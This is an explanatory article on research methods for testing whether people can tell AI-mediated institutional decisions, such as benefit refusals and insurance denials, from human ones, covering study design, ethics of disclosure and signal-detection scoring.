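# Measuring whether people can tell AI-mediated institutional decisions from human ones

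## What counts as an AI-mediated decision, and what there is to detect

Employers, insurers, banks and public agencies make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, which treatment to pay for and who gets a benefit. An AI-mediated decision is one in which an AI system made the decision, screened the cases, advised an official, gathered the information or wrote the explanation. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Researchers can measure whether decision subjects notice that AI took part, and whether noticing changes what they do. Few studies have tested this with people who received real decisions, and most have used chat conversations, voices or hypothetical cases.

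In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker with a damaged back applies for a disability benefit. Five weeks later, the agency refuses his claim in a four-sentence letter. The stated reason is that the medical evidence does not show that he is unable to do his former job, and he has 30 days to ask for a review. Any of five procedures could have produced this letter.

1. A caseworker reads the file, applies the rules and refuses. Software does no more than store the documents.
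2. AI advises and the caseworker decides. A model has read the file first and put a recommendation on the screen, perhaps with a score, which the caseworker may follow or ignore.
3. AI screens and a caseworker decides among the rest. The model approves the clear-cut claims without anyone looking at them. The worker's claim lands in the pile that remains, and a person refuses it. A screen can also run the other way and throw out weak claims before a person sees them.
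4. AI decides and a caseworker signs. The model has already marked the claim as refused, and the caseworker confirms it along with sixty others that morning.
5. An AI agent handles the whole case. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, using tools and contacting people, with little direction. Here it requests the hospital records, rings the worker to ask how far he can walk, weighs the answers, refuses the claim and sends the letter.

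The hardest distinction to draw is between a model that advises a caseworker and one whose decisions she only signs. She may see the same screen in both cases, with a recommendation and two buttons. The difference is whether she opens the file and has the time and authority to overrule the model. Managers can in good faith describe a procedure as advisory while their staff approve the recommendations just to get through their cases.

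AI can also take part without deciding anything. It may conduct an interview, prepare the file, or write the letter after a person has refused a claim. HR Dive reported a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it run the interview directly. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, includes one insurer's description of a tool that extracts information from scanned clinical documents and displays it to a clinician, who must review and edit the output. These tasks still matter to the outcome. If a caseworker refuses a claim based on an AI summary that leaves out the surgeon's note, the refusal rests partly on that omission.

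### How much institutions use it

In the insurance regulators' survey of 93 health insurers, 84% said they used AI or machine learning. That figure gives little idea of whether people or AI decide claims, because it includes marketing and fraud detection and rests on a wide definition of AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) explains that the regulators deliberately counted generalised linear models, a family of statistical formulas that they had left out of their surveys of car and home insurers.

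In a more useful question from the same survey, insurers divided their AI processes between automation, where no human intervenes; augmentation, where a human decides after seeing a model's suggested answer; and support, where the model provides information but no suggested answer. Of the 84 insurers in the results, 54 put automation at zero, 21 put it at 5%, and only two put it above 20%, both at 75%. These figures are self-reported and count processes rather than cases. One respondent called the question very poorly worded and wondered whether it covered "Spelling algorithms for Outlook". The categories also don't distinguish staff who weigh a model's suggestion from staff who merely sign off on it, so an insurer whose staff confirm whatever the model suggests could honestly report augmentation.

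Prior authorisation is an insurer's agreement, before a treatment, to pay for it. Insurers were far more willing to use AI to approve these requests than to deny them. Among 76 companies selling individual policies, NAIC found 52 that were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of them already had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, with four in production. One company explained that its model was meant only to approve requests or send them to a human for normal review, which is a form of screening that favours the patient.

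DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives newer figures for British finance, from a survey of 196 firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Of these firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators cautioned that the two samples differ. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Another 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Some 16% used agents for automated customer communications, and no more than 9% used them, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. By the firms' own account, then, agents that handle a whole case are still rare in this sector, though that may change. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said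 in a speech that it is "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to oversee everything agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*.

It is harder to tell how often AI makes hiring decisions. In a 2026 survey by the résumé company Resume Genius, 19% of hiring managers said AI screened out some candidates using rules that humans had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject people with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The gap is probably due more to differences in the surveys' questions and respondents than to any change in practice. Neither survey gives a reliable estimate of how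 often rejected applicants were screened by AI.

### Actual, perceived and disclosed automation

The phrase "AI was involved" can refer to three things. Actual automation is what AI did in the case. Perceived automation is what the decision subject believes AI did, and disclosed automation is what the institution tells them it did.

Suppose the model marked the warehouse worker's claim as refused, and a caseworker confirmed the refusal without opening the file. The agency ends its letter by saying that a member of staff has reviewed the claim, and does not mention AI. The worker remembers a friendly woman at the intake desk and assumes that she turned him down. His belief and the agency's letter both imply that a person assessed the claim, but in practice only the model did.

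If the agency now adds a line to all its letters saying that it may use automated tools to process claims, the disclosure becomes accurate but vague. If the worker stops reading before that line, which comes last, his belief doesn't change. If he reads it, he may conclude that a machine refused his claim. But if the tool only scanned his form and a caseworker did everything else, the notice has misled him into thinking AI did more than it did.

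Keith Magnuson is an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, refused to cover a steroid injection that was part of his treatment (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). His doctors sent more documentation and asked again, then asked a third time. Magnuson found out that AI was involved only at the third refusal. He recalls thinking "It's a bot?", which means his perceived automation went from none to total.

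Whether Magnuson was right the second time depends on how a clinician reviewed his case. His request had gone through a pilot scheme called WISeR, in which AI assesses whether certain procedures may go ahead. The scheme's rules require a human clinician at the technology company to manually review every denial the AI makes. If the clinician read Magnuson's records and agreed, a person did refuse him, but if the clinician approved the denial without reading them, "a bot" is a fair description. An outsider has no good way to find out which happened. Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, told Knowles he thinks the scheme is "a complete black box". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March for information about it (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

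Word choice can also make an institution's disclosure differ from its practice. David Cordani, chief executive of the insurer Cigna, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Cigna is defending a lawsuit over how it denies claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. ProPublica and other outlets have reported that insurers' algorithms deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. Whether a statement like Cordani's conflicts with such reports depends on what the speaker means by AI and by using it for a denial. An insurer whose model approves the easy requests and leaves the rest to staff could truthfully say the same thing, even though the model determines which requests staff review.

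Institutions often tell people very little. Regulators asked the health insurers whether they inform consumers, beyond what US credit-reporting law requires, about what data they collect and how they use it. Humphreys reports that 36% answered yes for claims and prior authorisation. The question was about data, so a company could answer yes without mentioning AI to patients.

A researcher therefore has to measure the three quantities using different sources. Data on actual automation has to come from the institution's records of the case, because neither the letter nor the claimant can provide it.

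### Detecting a decider and detecting a writer

The familiar way to tell a machine from a person is through conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and guesses which it is. The judge can ask follow-up questions, and the messages come directly from the partner.

The warehouse worker has a refusal, four sentences of text, and nobody to question. Even a longer text would be evidence about its writer, who may not have made the decision. Suppose a caseworker refuses the claim and has AI draft the letter. A claimant who recognises the AI's prose concludes that a machine turned him down. Or suppose a model refuses the claim and the agency's software inserts a paragraph that a civil servant wrote in 2009. A claimant who recognises human prose concludes that a human decided. Both are wrong about who decided, but an experiment that scored them on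 who wrote the letter would count both as correct.

The letter is poor evidence even of whether a human or an AI wrote it. Institutional prose was formulaic long before AI. Lawyers approve standard paragraphs and clerks choose among them, so a careful human produces text with an even tone, no slips and hardly any detail about the person it concerns. Those features might reasonably make someone suspect AI in a chat, but they are normal in a refusal letter from either source.

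The outcome also affects people's guesses about who decided. Magnuson's outrage about AI came after three refusals, and a patient whose injection was approved at the first attempt would have had little reason to wonder who approved it. Someone who finds a refusal absurd may take the absurdity as a sign that a machine decided. Among insurers that use AI only for approvals, that inference would be systematically wrong, because a human decides every refusal and the cases no human considers are all approved. A refused patient there who guessed "AI" would be wrong about who refused the request, though right that AI had been involved in the case.

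People sometimes have evidence about whether a human or an AI made a decision. A refusal that arrives ninety seconds after a forty-page medical file is uploaded almost certainly did not come from a human who read the file. A long wait, however, doesn't show that a human decided. Doctors in the WISeR scheme expected answers within 72 hours, but Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that people had waited four weeks or more. A patient who took the delay as a sign of an overworked human would have been misled. A telephone call from an AI agent gives the claimant more evidence, and makes the task more like identifying an AI in conversation. But a claimant who correctly identifies the interviewer as an AI still doesn't know whether an AI decides the claim.

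### Rights that depend on knowing

Some legal protections apply only where AI played a particular part in a decision. For example, Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (2026) notes that California bars health insurers from denying medically necessary care solely on the basis of an algorithm and requires licensed human review of such denials. A patient who believes a doctor denied her care has no reason to complain that this review didn't happen.

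The warehouse worker would be in the same position if his right to a human review depended on a machine having decided his claim. He would have 30 days to assert something he cannot observe, despite a letter stating that a member of staff had reviewed the claim. He could also be harmed by wrongly believing that a machine had refused him, because he might spend the 30 days demanding a human review and never send in the surgeon's report that was missing from his file.

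An ordinary appeal avoids much of this because it is open to everyone, whether a person or an AI made the decision. Magnuson's doctors asked for approval again without needing to know anything about AI. But until Magnuson learned about the AI, he had no particular reason to ask whether a person had read the extra documents his doctors sent.

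## Designing a detection test

In a detection test, people look at decisions whose origin the researcher already knows and say who they think made each one. Magnuson had no way to find out who had refused him, and a researcher in the same position couldn't score the answers. The first step is therefore to find an institution that will share its case logs. Several later mistakes can make the result invalid without lowering the score, but most of them leave a pattern in the data.

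### What to detect

A researcher could ask the warehouse worker any of three questions: who refused his claim, who phoned to ask how far he can walk, or who wrote his letter. The answers are the same if an AI agent handled the whole case, but in most other procedures they can differ. If the question is only "Was AI involved?", each participant can answer about a different task. It is safer to ask about one task at a time ("Who decided to refuse this claim?") and to score each answer against the log entry for that task.

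Participants asked who made a decision may instead judge who wrote the letter. The sample therefore needs some refusals decided by a caseworker but explained in an AI-written letter, and some decided by a model but explained in a paragraph that staff wrote years ago. If people answer "AI decided" more often for AI-written letters, and equally often whether a caseworker or a model decided, they are detecting the writer rather than the decider.

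The researcher also has to define what counts as an AI decision when a model recommends and a caseworker confirms. One workable rule is to count a refusal as the model's if the log shows that nobody opened the file. Miscoded cases pull measured accuracy toward chance, which is also the result when participants can't tell the difference. Rescoring only the clearest cases, in which either no model or no human was involved, helps to separate these two explanations, although those cases may also be easier to judge.

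### The material

Past cases are realistic, but institutions rarely send the same kind of claim to both a model and human caseworkers. Suppose the model refuses 70% of the claims it handles and caseworkers refuse 30%. In a sample split evenly between the two, a participant who answers "AI" to every refusal and "human" to every approval will be right 70% of the time, despite being unable to tell the model's decisions from the caseworkers'. The overall score doesn't show this, but scoring the refusals separately does, because the participant answers "AI" as often for the caseworkers' refusals as for the model's.

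*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit art they liked to human makers, whatever its actual source. Claimants might likewise credit approvals to humans, even if they know nothing about the agency's refusal rates, so the human and AI decisions in the test should include the same share of refusals.

In a matched-case design, a caseworker and a model each decide the same claims, and the researcher keeps only the claims on which they agree. This excludes disagreements, which may be where the decider is easiest to identify. If both decisions then use the same standard letter, the two versions are identical and participants can score above chance only by luck. Matching should remove incidental differences but keep those that come from the decider, such as which medical evidence the reasons mention.

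Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put the same 18 legal questions to ChatGPT and to British lawyers, who did not know the study's design, in *Objection Overruled!*. The lawyers often began by restating the facts, so the researchers cut those openings. For the detection task, they also cut phrases such as "As a lawyer" from three of the AI answers. Participants could have used either cue to sort the texts without reading the advice.

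Length is harder to control. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared short explanations by students and by GPT-4 of why an act was wrong. They corrected the grammar in both sets and capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters, but its passages still averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. About 70% of participants later named length as a difference. The researchers had deliberately left the gap to keep GPT-4's answers close to its ordinary output. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but an agency's letter template largely fixes the length, so a gap would give participants a cue that claimants never see. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) avoided the problem by cutting every article at 150 words, but cutting a refusal letter that way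 might remove its appeal instructions.

Speed and typing errors are also clues, and real claimants sometimes have them, so removing the dates of the claim and the decision makes the test harder than the real task. Showing the dates to only some participants is better, because the difference in accuracy between the two groups then measures how much timing contributes. The same goes for a caseworker's misspellings. In live chat, participants' own devices can also affect response times. *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, which measured response times, barred mobile devices because people type at different speeds on them.

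Researchers can easily check for all these leaks by writing a crude rule that guesses the decider from length alone or from the outcome alone. If the rule is about as accurate as the participants, they may have relied only on that cue.

The choice of cases can also predetermine the result. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) had 169 people rate computer-generated faces from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI), and looked for faces whose average rating was reliably above 60. Their study needed faces that people already agreed looked artificial, but selecting cases this way for a detection test would guarantee a high score on the AI cases. Drawing cases at random from the agency's logs avoids the problem.

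### The form of the question

The simplest detection test is a yes-or-no question. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people who had read stories about a civic issue answered the question "Do you think the stories are generated by AI?" Anyone can answer this by phone in a few seconds. The weakness is response bias, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the evidence. Someone who always answers "yes" gets every AI case right and every human case wrong, so only a test that includes human cases can reveal the bias.

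Aharoni and colleagues showed participants passages in pairs and asked which one a computer had written. Each pair contained exactly one computer-written passage, so a general suspicion of AI couldn't raise a participant's score. They also varied the positions so that always choosing the left-hand passage wouldn't help. But claimants don't receive decisions in pairs, knowing that a machine wrote one of them. A paired test is therefore probably easier than the task they face, and its score would overstate how well they could judge a single letter.

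A confidence scale works better for a single letter. Schneiders and colleagues used a six-point scale from "Definitely LLM generated" to "Definitely lawyer generated" (a large language model, or LLM, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). The scale has no midpoint, so everyone has to lean one way. The graded answers also let researchers separate response bias from sensitivity, which is how well a person tells AI cases from human ones. If nearly all the answers fall on the middle two points, people are guessing, which a yes-or-no question would not have shown.

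Participants shouldn't learn whether they were right until the end of the test, because real claimants don't get to practice with feedback. *A Minimal Turing Test* gave participants no feedback so that they couldn't develop a strategy by trial and error. Where participants have accidentally received feedback, their accuracy rises from the early cases to the late ones.

Neither "AI" nor "human" is the right answer for a mixed decision, such as when a model recommended a refusal and a caseworker thought about it and agreed. On a slider from "all human" to "all AI", 50 could mean "half and half" or "no idea". Mitrevska and colleagues asked for a separate confidence rating beside their slider, which would help to tell these apart. For institutional decisions, it is probably better to list the tasks (gathering the evidence, recommending, deciding, checking, writing) and offer "a person", "AI",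 "both" and "don't know" for each. The researcher can then compare each answer with the log.

### Asking before prompting

Prompted detection is the judgement people make when asked whether AI was involved in a decision. Spontaneous suspicion is suspecting AI involvement without being asked. A test that measures both should measure spontaneous suspicion first, because asking about AI changes what people think.

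Mentioning AI can change how people judge a message. For *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) analysed answers from 647 people in the United States who were asked to imagine an email from someone called Alex. They had been recruited for a survey on "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication", with no mention of AI. People who were told nothing about the email's origin judged Alex about as favourably as people who were told that Alex wrote every word (0.43 and 0.39, on a scale whose average is zero). Those who were told that AI wrote the whole message gave an average of −0.94. Another group read a description of AI chatbots and a statement that Alex might or might not have used one. Their average was 0.13, although they knew no more about Alex than the people who were told nothing. The emails were imaginary, but a consent form headed "AI in benefit decisions" could easily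 have the same effect on a claimant.

So the interviewer asks open questions before she mentions AI. She asks how the agency dealt with the claim, then who the claimant thinks decided it and why, and offers no list of answers.

Aharoni and colleagues first had participants rate pairs of passages without knowing that any came from a computer. Participants then guessed who wrote the passages from a list of student groups, with a space for "some other source". Only seven of 286 people, or 2.5%, named AI. After learning that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80.1% picked it out more than half the time. Reporting only the 80.1% would suggest that people notice AI unprompted, when almost none of these participants did. The 2.5% may be too low, because people given a list of student groups are more likely to choose students. The 80.1% may be partly due to participants reading the same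 passages a second time.

If a study accidentally prompts people to suspect AI, about as many participants mention AI on their own as detect it when asked, and their open answers repeat phrases from the invitation. Researchers could test for this by giving a random half of the participants a more neutral invitation.

Another approach is to search existing conversations for people who bring up AI themselves. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are you an AI?* with 75,777 chats on an Indian crisis helpline. Clients suspected AI in 1.5% of the chats, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The counsellors were all human and the helpline forbade them to use AI in chats, so nearly all of this suspicion was presumably mistaken, apart from some that the automated welcome messages may have caused. Clients became suspicious when counsellors didn't answer their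 questions, repeated themselves or replied slowly. If the helpline had used AI in every chat, the same rise would have looked like people getting better at spotting it.

Such counts also miss people who never voice their suspicion. *RealityTest* (2026) gave 784 people various imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. In others they asked personal questions or set a task, and 37% of the replies didn't openly probe at all. A search of call transcripts for "are you a bot" would miss most of these replies. The recipient of a letter has nobody to ask, so the researcher has to interview them.

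Asking people after they have been told the truth is no substitute for asking them beforehand. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) told participants that they had just been talking to an AI, then asked how long it had taken them to realise. Participants could answer "not at all", but people who know the answer easily persuade themselves that they knew it all along. If more people claim to have realised than identified the AI before being told, the difference is probably due to hindsight.

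### Who takes part

Aharoni, Schneiders, Zhu and their colleagues all used paid online respondents, who are quick to recruit and will read twenty cases in a row. But these respondents have nothing at stake and don't know the file. The warehouse worker knows that his surgeon's report was missing and may notice that the letter ignores something he said on the phone, while a stranger reading the same letter sees nothing odd. But the worker may also be angry, or too worried to read to the end. Paid respondents could therefore do better or worse than claimants, and only a study with both groups would show which.

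People who agree to be interviewed about a real decision may not be typical of everyone who received one. If an agency refuses 40% of claims but 65% of the people interviewed were refused, the sample overrepresents refused claimants. The researcher can correct for this by weighting the answers to match the agency's refusal rate. It is harder to correct for refused claimants who take part because they already suspect that a machine made the decision.

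Online panels now also carry the risk that respondents will submit AI-generated answers. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes 49 suspicious survey responses, of which a commercial detector classed 38 as fully AI-generated. The detector gave seven a score of zero, including some with the same structure as the rest, apparently because respondents had edited the text. AI-generated answers would do the most damage to the open questions about spontaneous suspicion, where a chatbot's guess could be mistaken for a person's. The warning sign is an unusual structure shared by answers from different people.

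A reasonable compromise is to recruit people who have claimed a benefit before and show them other people's cases. They know what a decision letter means to a claimant, but the outcomes of these cases don't affect them.

### Varying the actual and the stated source

A detection test doesn't tell participants whether a decision involved AI. To measure how beliefs about the source affect people, the researcher has to tell them a source. If that information is always true, every AI case carries an AI label, and the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the AI itself.

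The effect of who wrote a reply and the effect of who people believe wrote it may cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people received emotional support from a human or an AI. They generally rated the AI's replies as more supportive, but felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When both kinds of reply were labeled accurately, the ratings were equal. Anyone who ran only this comparison would conclude that the source made no difference.

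In a crossed design, the researcher varies the actual source and the stated source independently, so some of the stated sources are false. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people in a laboratory real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Brain responses were the same for both kinds of face but varied with the label. Labels that contradicted the actual source produced a stronger signal of re-evaluation than no label did. The researchers conclude that the faces gave viewers no reliable clue to their source. However, a false label can seem wrong only to someone who has picked up something from the face, and gaze also differed slightly between the two kinds. A test that used only true labels could not have revealed this conflict.

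*When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) examined both perceived and actual authorship of government foresight reports in a preregistered online experiment with 307 participants. The experiment measured how convincing people found the reports and whether they were willing to read them. A detection test could also separate perceived from actual authorship in decision letters, although a foresight report makes no decision about its reader, and being convinced by a text is different from detecting its author.

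An attribution experiment is simpler because it keeps the decision the same and varies only who is said to have made it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each would repay. The text attributed the predictions to either "a credit analyst" or "a statistical model", but they were otherwise identical. People rated the model 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst and 0.41 less understandable, and were 0.53 less willing to see their own bank use it.

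Since nothing else differed, the label caused the gap. The experiment can't show whether people would recognise a real analyst's work, because no analyst made any of the predictions. Mok and colleagues also crossed the label with bias, so that for half the participants, all the wrong predictions were about women. No clear gap between the analyst and model labels appeared until participants saw the first wrong prediction, so a version with only correct predictions might have found no gap.

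If the two texts in a test differ, the labels should be swapped between groups of participants. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) used two human-written legal documents of about 200 and 250 words. One group saw the shorter document labeled as AI-written and the longer one as human-written, and the other group saw the labels reversed. If readers simply prefer longer documents, the apparent effect of the label changes direction between the groups. It also helps to ask all participants at the end what the label was, because if a label had no effect on people who can't recall it, it may just have been too small.

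### A design for a benefits agency

Suppose the warehouse worker's agency is halfway through introducing its model. In some offices caseworkers read and decide every claim, while in others the model marks the claim and a caseworker confirms it, usually without opening the file. The agency wants to know whether claimants can tell which process handled their claim. It needs two studies because only one can safely include false statements.

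The first test uses real claimants. Researchers from outside the agency draw recent decisions at random from both kinds of office, with equal numbers of approvals and refusals from each. They leave out cases with no record in the log of what the caseworker did. The comparison is fairer if the offices are similar, since claimants in a city and a rural district may differ in more than who decided their claims. An interviewer who doesn't know how the agency decided the case phones the claimant within ten days of the letter. She asks about the claimant's experience, then who they think decided the claim and why. Next she explains that staff decide some claims and software decides others, and asks which decided theirs, with answers on a six-point scale. She then asks separate questions about the phone interview and the letter.

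The second study uses past claimants and closed files with the names changed. A caseworker and the model have each written reasons for the same outcome. The researcher randomly adds one of two statements, or none.

| Who actually decided | No statement | "A caseworker decided this claim" | "An automated system decided this claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Detection test | True | False |
| Model | Detection test | False | True |

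Comparing the rows shows the effect of the actual decider's reasons, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the statement. Participants should guess the decider only where there is no statement. If the researcher asks in every cell, people who believe the statements will be right only where the statement is true, so their average accuracy will be near 50% however perceptive they are.

Letters to people with a live claim should not contain false statements. A false belief about who decided could lead a claimant to waste his 30 days on the wrong request, or not to appeal at all. An explanation two months later can't undo that harm, and consent to "a study of decision letters" doesn't cover it.

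The first study contains no false statements, but its invitation leaves out any mention of AI. The consent form can say that the researchers will explain part of the purpose at the end, and that participants may then withdraw their answers. It should also promise that the agency will never see individual answers, because people who depend on a benefit may otherwise say what they think the agency wants to hear. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan in advance. A review board determined that the helpline study's analysis of existing chats was not human-subjects research, but phoning claimants changes what they know and may change what they do.

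The hardest part is choosing when to tell claimants who decided their claims. Telling them before the appeal deadline may alter their appeals, but waiting until it has passed withholds something they could have used. The claimants' interests should come first, so the interviewer should explain at the end of the interview call, and the agency should restart the 30-day appeal period from that date. These claimants' appeals will then no longer show what people do without the researchers' intervention, so a study of appeals needs a different sample.

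The debriefing has to be specific. Mok and colleagues told their participants that the data, the predictions and the predictor were fictional, which is enough when the loan is imaginary. Participants in the second study should be told which of their labels were false, or they may leave with wrong beliefs about the agency. A claimant in the first study needs to be told something like, "The agency's software marked your claim as refused, and a member of staff confirmed it without opening your file. You have until 14 March to ask for a review, and you don't need to mention the software to get one."

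Claimants should also be told if a person decided their case. Readers of the civic stories were all told whether AI had written them, and one reader of AI-generated stories reported no longer valuing the stories. Some claimants will react the same way, which is a good reason to collect every rating before the explanation begins, but not to soften the explanation.

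## Scoring the answers

After the phone calls, the researchers have each claimant's answer and the agency's log of who decided each claim. The obvious score, the percentage of answers that match the log, can be high even when claimants can't tell AI decisions from human ones. If AI decides 80% of the claims, a group of claimants who all answer "AI" without opening their letters would score 80%. If the agency cut the AI share to 10%, the same group would score 10%.

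If half the decisions in the sample are AI-mediated and half are human, anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%, so that strategy does no better than guessing. But the overall score doesn't show whether people tend to answer "AI" or "human", and a strong tendency either way can keep the score near 50% even when people have a slight ability to tell the two apart.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

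Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, starts with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI cases that people call "AI". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human cases that they call "AI". Both rates are 100% for someone who always answers "AI", so she isn't telling the two kinds of case apart.

The theory assumes that each case leaves an impression of how machine-like it seems, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that people answer "AI" when the impression passes some cut-off. The function z converts a rate into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its middle. A rate of 50% gives a z of 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for sensitivity (d') and response bias (c):

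d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d' of zero means people can't tell AI cases from human ones at all, and higher values mean they can tell them apart better. A negative c means they lean toward answering "AI", and a positive c means they lean toward "human". Some researchers omit the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning of c.

Suppose the agency tests a suspicious group of claimants and a trusting group. The suspicious group has an H of 0.70 and an F of 0.60, which convert to z scores of 0.524 and 0.253. The trusting group has an H of 0.15 and an F of 0.10, with z scores of −1.036 and −1.282.

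| | Suspicious group | Trusting group |
|---|---|---|
| AI cases called "AI" (H) | 70% | 15% |
| Human cases called "AI" (F) | 60% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.39 | 1.16 |
| Correct if AI decides 80% of cases | 64% | 30% |
| Correct if AI decides 50% of cases | 55% | 52.5% |
| Correct if AI decides 10% of cases | 43% | 82.5% |

The two groups are almost equally bad at detecting AI, but one suspects it often and the other rarely. The suspicious group therefore gets a far higher percentage correct than the other where AI decides most claims, and a far lower one where it decides few.

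A general leaning toward answering "human" is easy to mistake for skill because it raises accuracy on human texts and lowers it on AI texts. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers identified human poems more accurately than AI poems. Such a leaning could produce this pattern even if human poetry were no easier to recognise.

The choice of bias measure also matters. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in online groups of three, where some teammates were undisclosed AI agents. Participants called 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones "AI", for a d' of 0.117. The paper reports only a slight tendency to answer "human", based on an older measure of bias, β. Its value was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But the logarithm of β is c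 multiplied by d', so β stays near 1 whenever people detect almost nothing, even if they clearly favour one answer. The same two rates give a c of about 0.54, which is a considerable bias toward "human".

Pooling people with different leanings makes them look less sensitive than they are. If the suspicious and trusting groups are the same size and the researcher merges their answers, H is 42.5%, F is 35%, and d' falls to 0.20, which is lower than in either group. It is better to use a model that can estimate sensitivity while letting each person have their own leaning, such as the regression models described below.

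Estimating d' separately for each person requires many judgments per person. A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z score, so Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. With this correction, someone who judges one AI case and one human case can only score −1.35, 0 or 1.35. Yan and colleagues had each participant judge two teammates. They take the clustering of individual scores around zero as evidence that the average did not hide a skilled minority, but two judgments are too few to identify a skilled person.

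### What an "AI" answer is worth

When someone in the suspicious group says that AI decided her claim, the chance that she is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which AI was involved. If AI decided 800 of 1,000 claims, the group calls 560 of those "AI", along with 120 of the 200 that caseworkers decided. So 560 of the 680 "AI" answers, or 82%, are right. If AI decided only 100, the group gives 70 correct "AI" answers and 540 wrong ones, so only 11% are right.

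This is Bayes' rule. With b as the base rate, the chance that an "AI" answer is right is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

The agency learns little from either answer, because the base rate alone already puts the chance that AI made the decision at 80% in one case and 10% in the other. The trusting group answers "AI" less often, but those answers are slightly more informative. They raise the chances to 86% and 14%, because the group's H is 1.5 times its F, compared with 1.17 times for the suspicious group. If most complaints about AI decisions turn out to be correct, the reason may be that the agency uses AI for most decisions.

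These calculations assume that people keep the same H and F when the base rate changes, but people who know about the change may not. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, varying the share of fakes changed people's response bias but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a way to measure how far a judge should adjust. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that any given text is AI go from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, so an ideal judge multiplies the odds by 16. The paper applies this test to language models, but researchers could also give claimants the same two stated shares.

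### Showing that people cannot tell

Suppose claimants get 55 of 100 judgments right. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the result is not significant. This does not show that claimants can't tell the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 45% to 65%. The data are compatible with guessing and also with being right almost two times in three. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The study may have been too small to detect an effect.

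An equivalence test can show that accuracy is close enough to 50% for the difference not to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly 50%. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points either side of 50%, then tests whether accuracies of 45% or less and of 55% or more can each be ruled out. If both can be ruled out at the 5% level, the researcher can call people's ability to tell the decisions apart negligible. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%.

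*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) requires researchers to fix the margin before the experiment, because someone who has already seen the results can always find a margin that those results pass. The margin also needs a practical justification. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain researchers, who use a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because that is the point at which patients feel slightly better. An agency might accept a margin of 5 percentage points because it means only five more correct answers per hundred than guessing would produce.

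With that margin, a study needs about 1,080 independent judgments for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing if people really are guessing. The calculation is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,080

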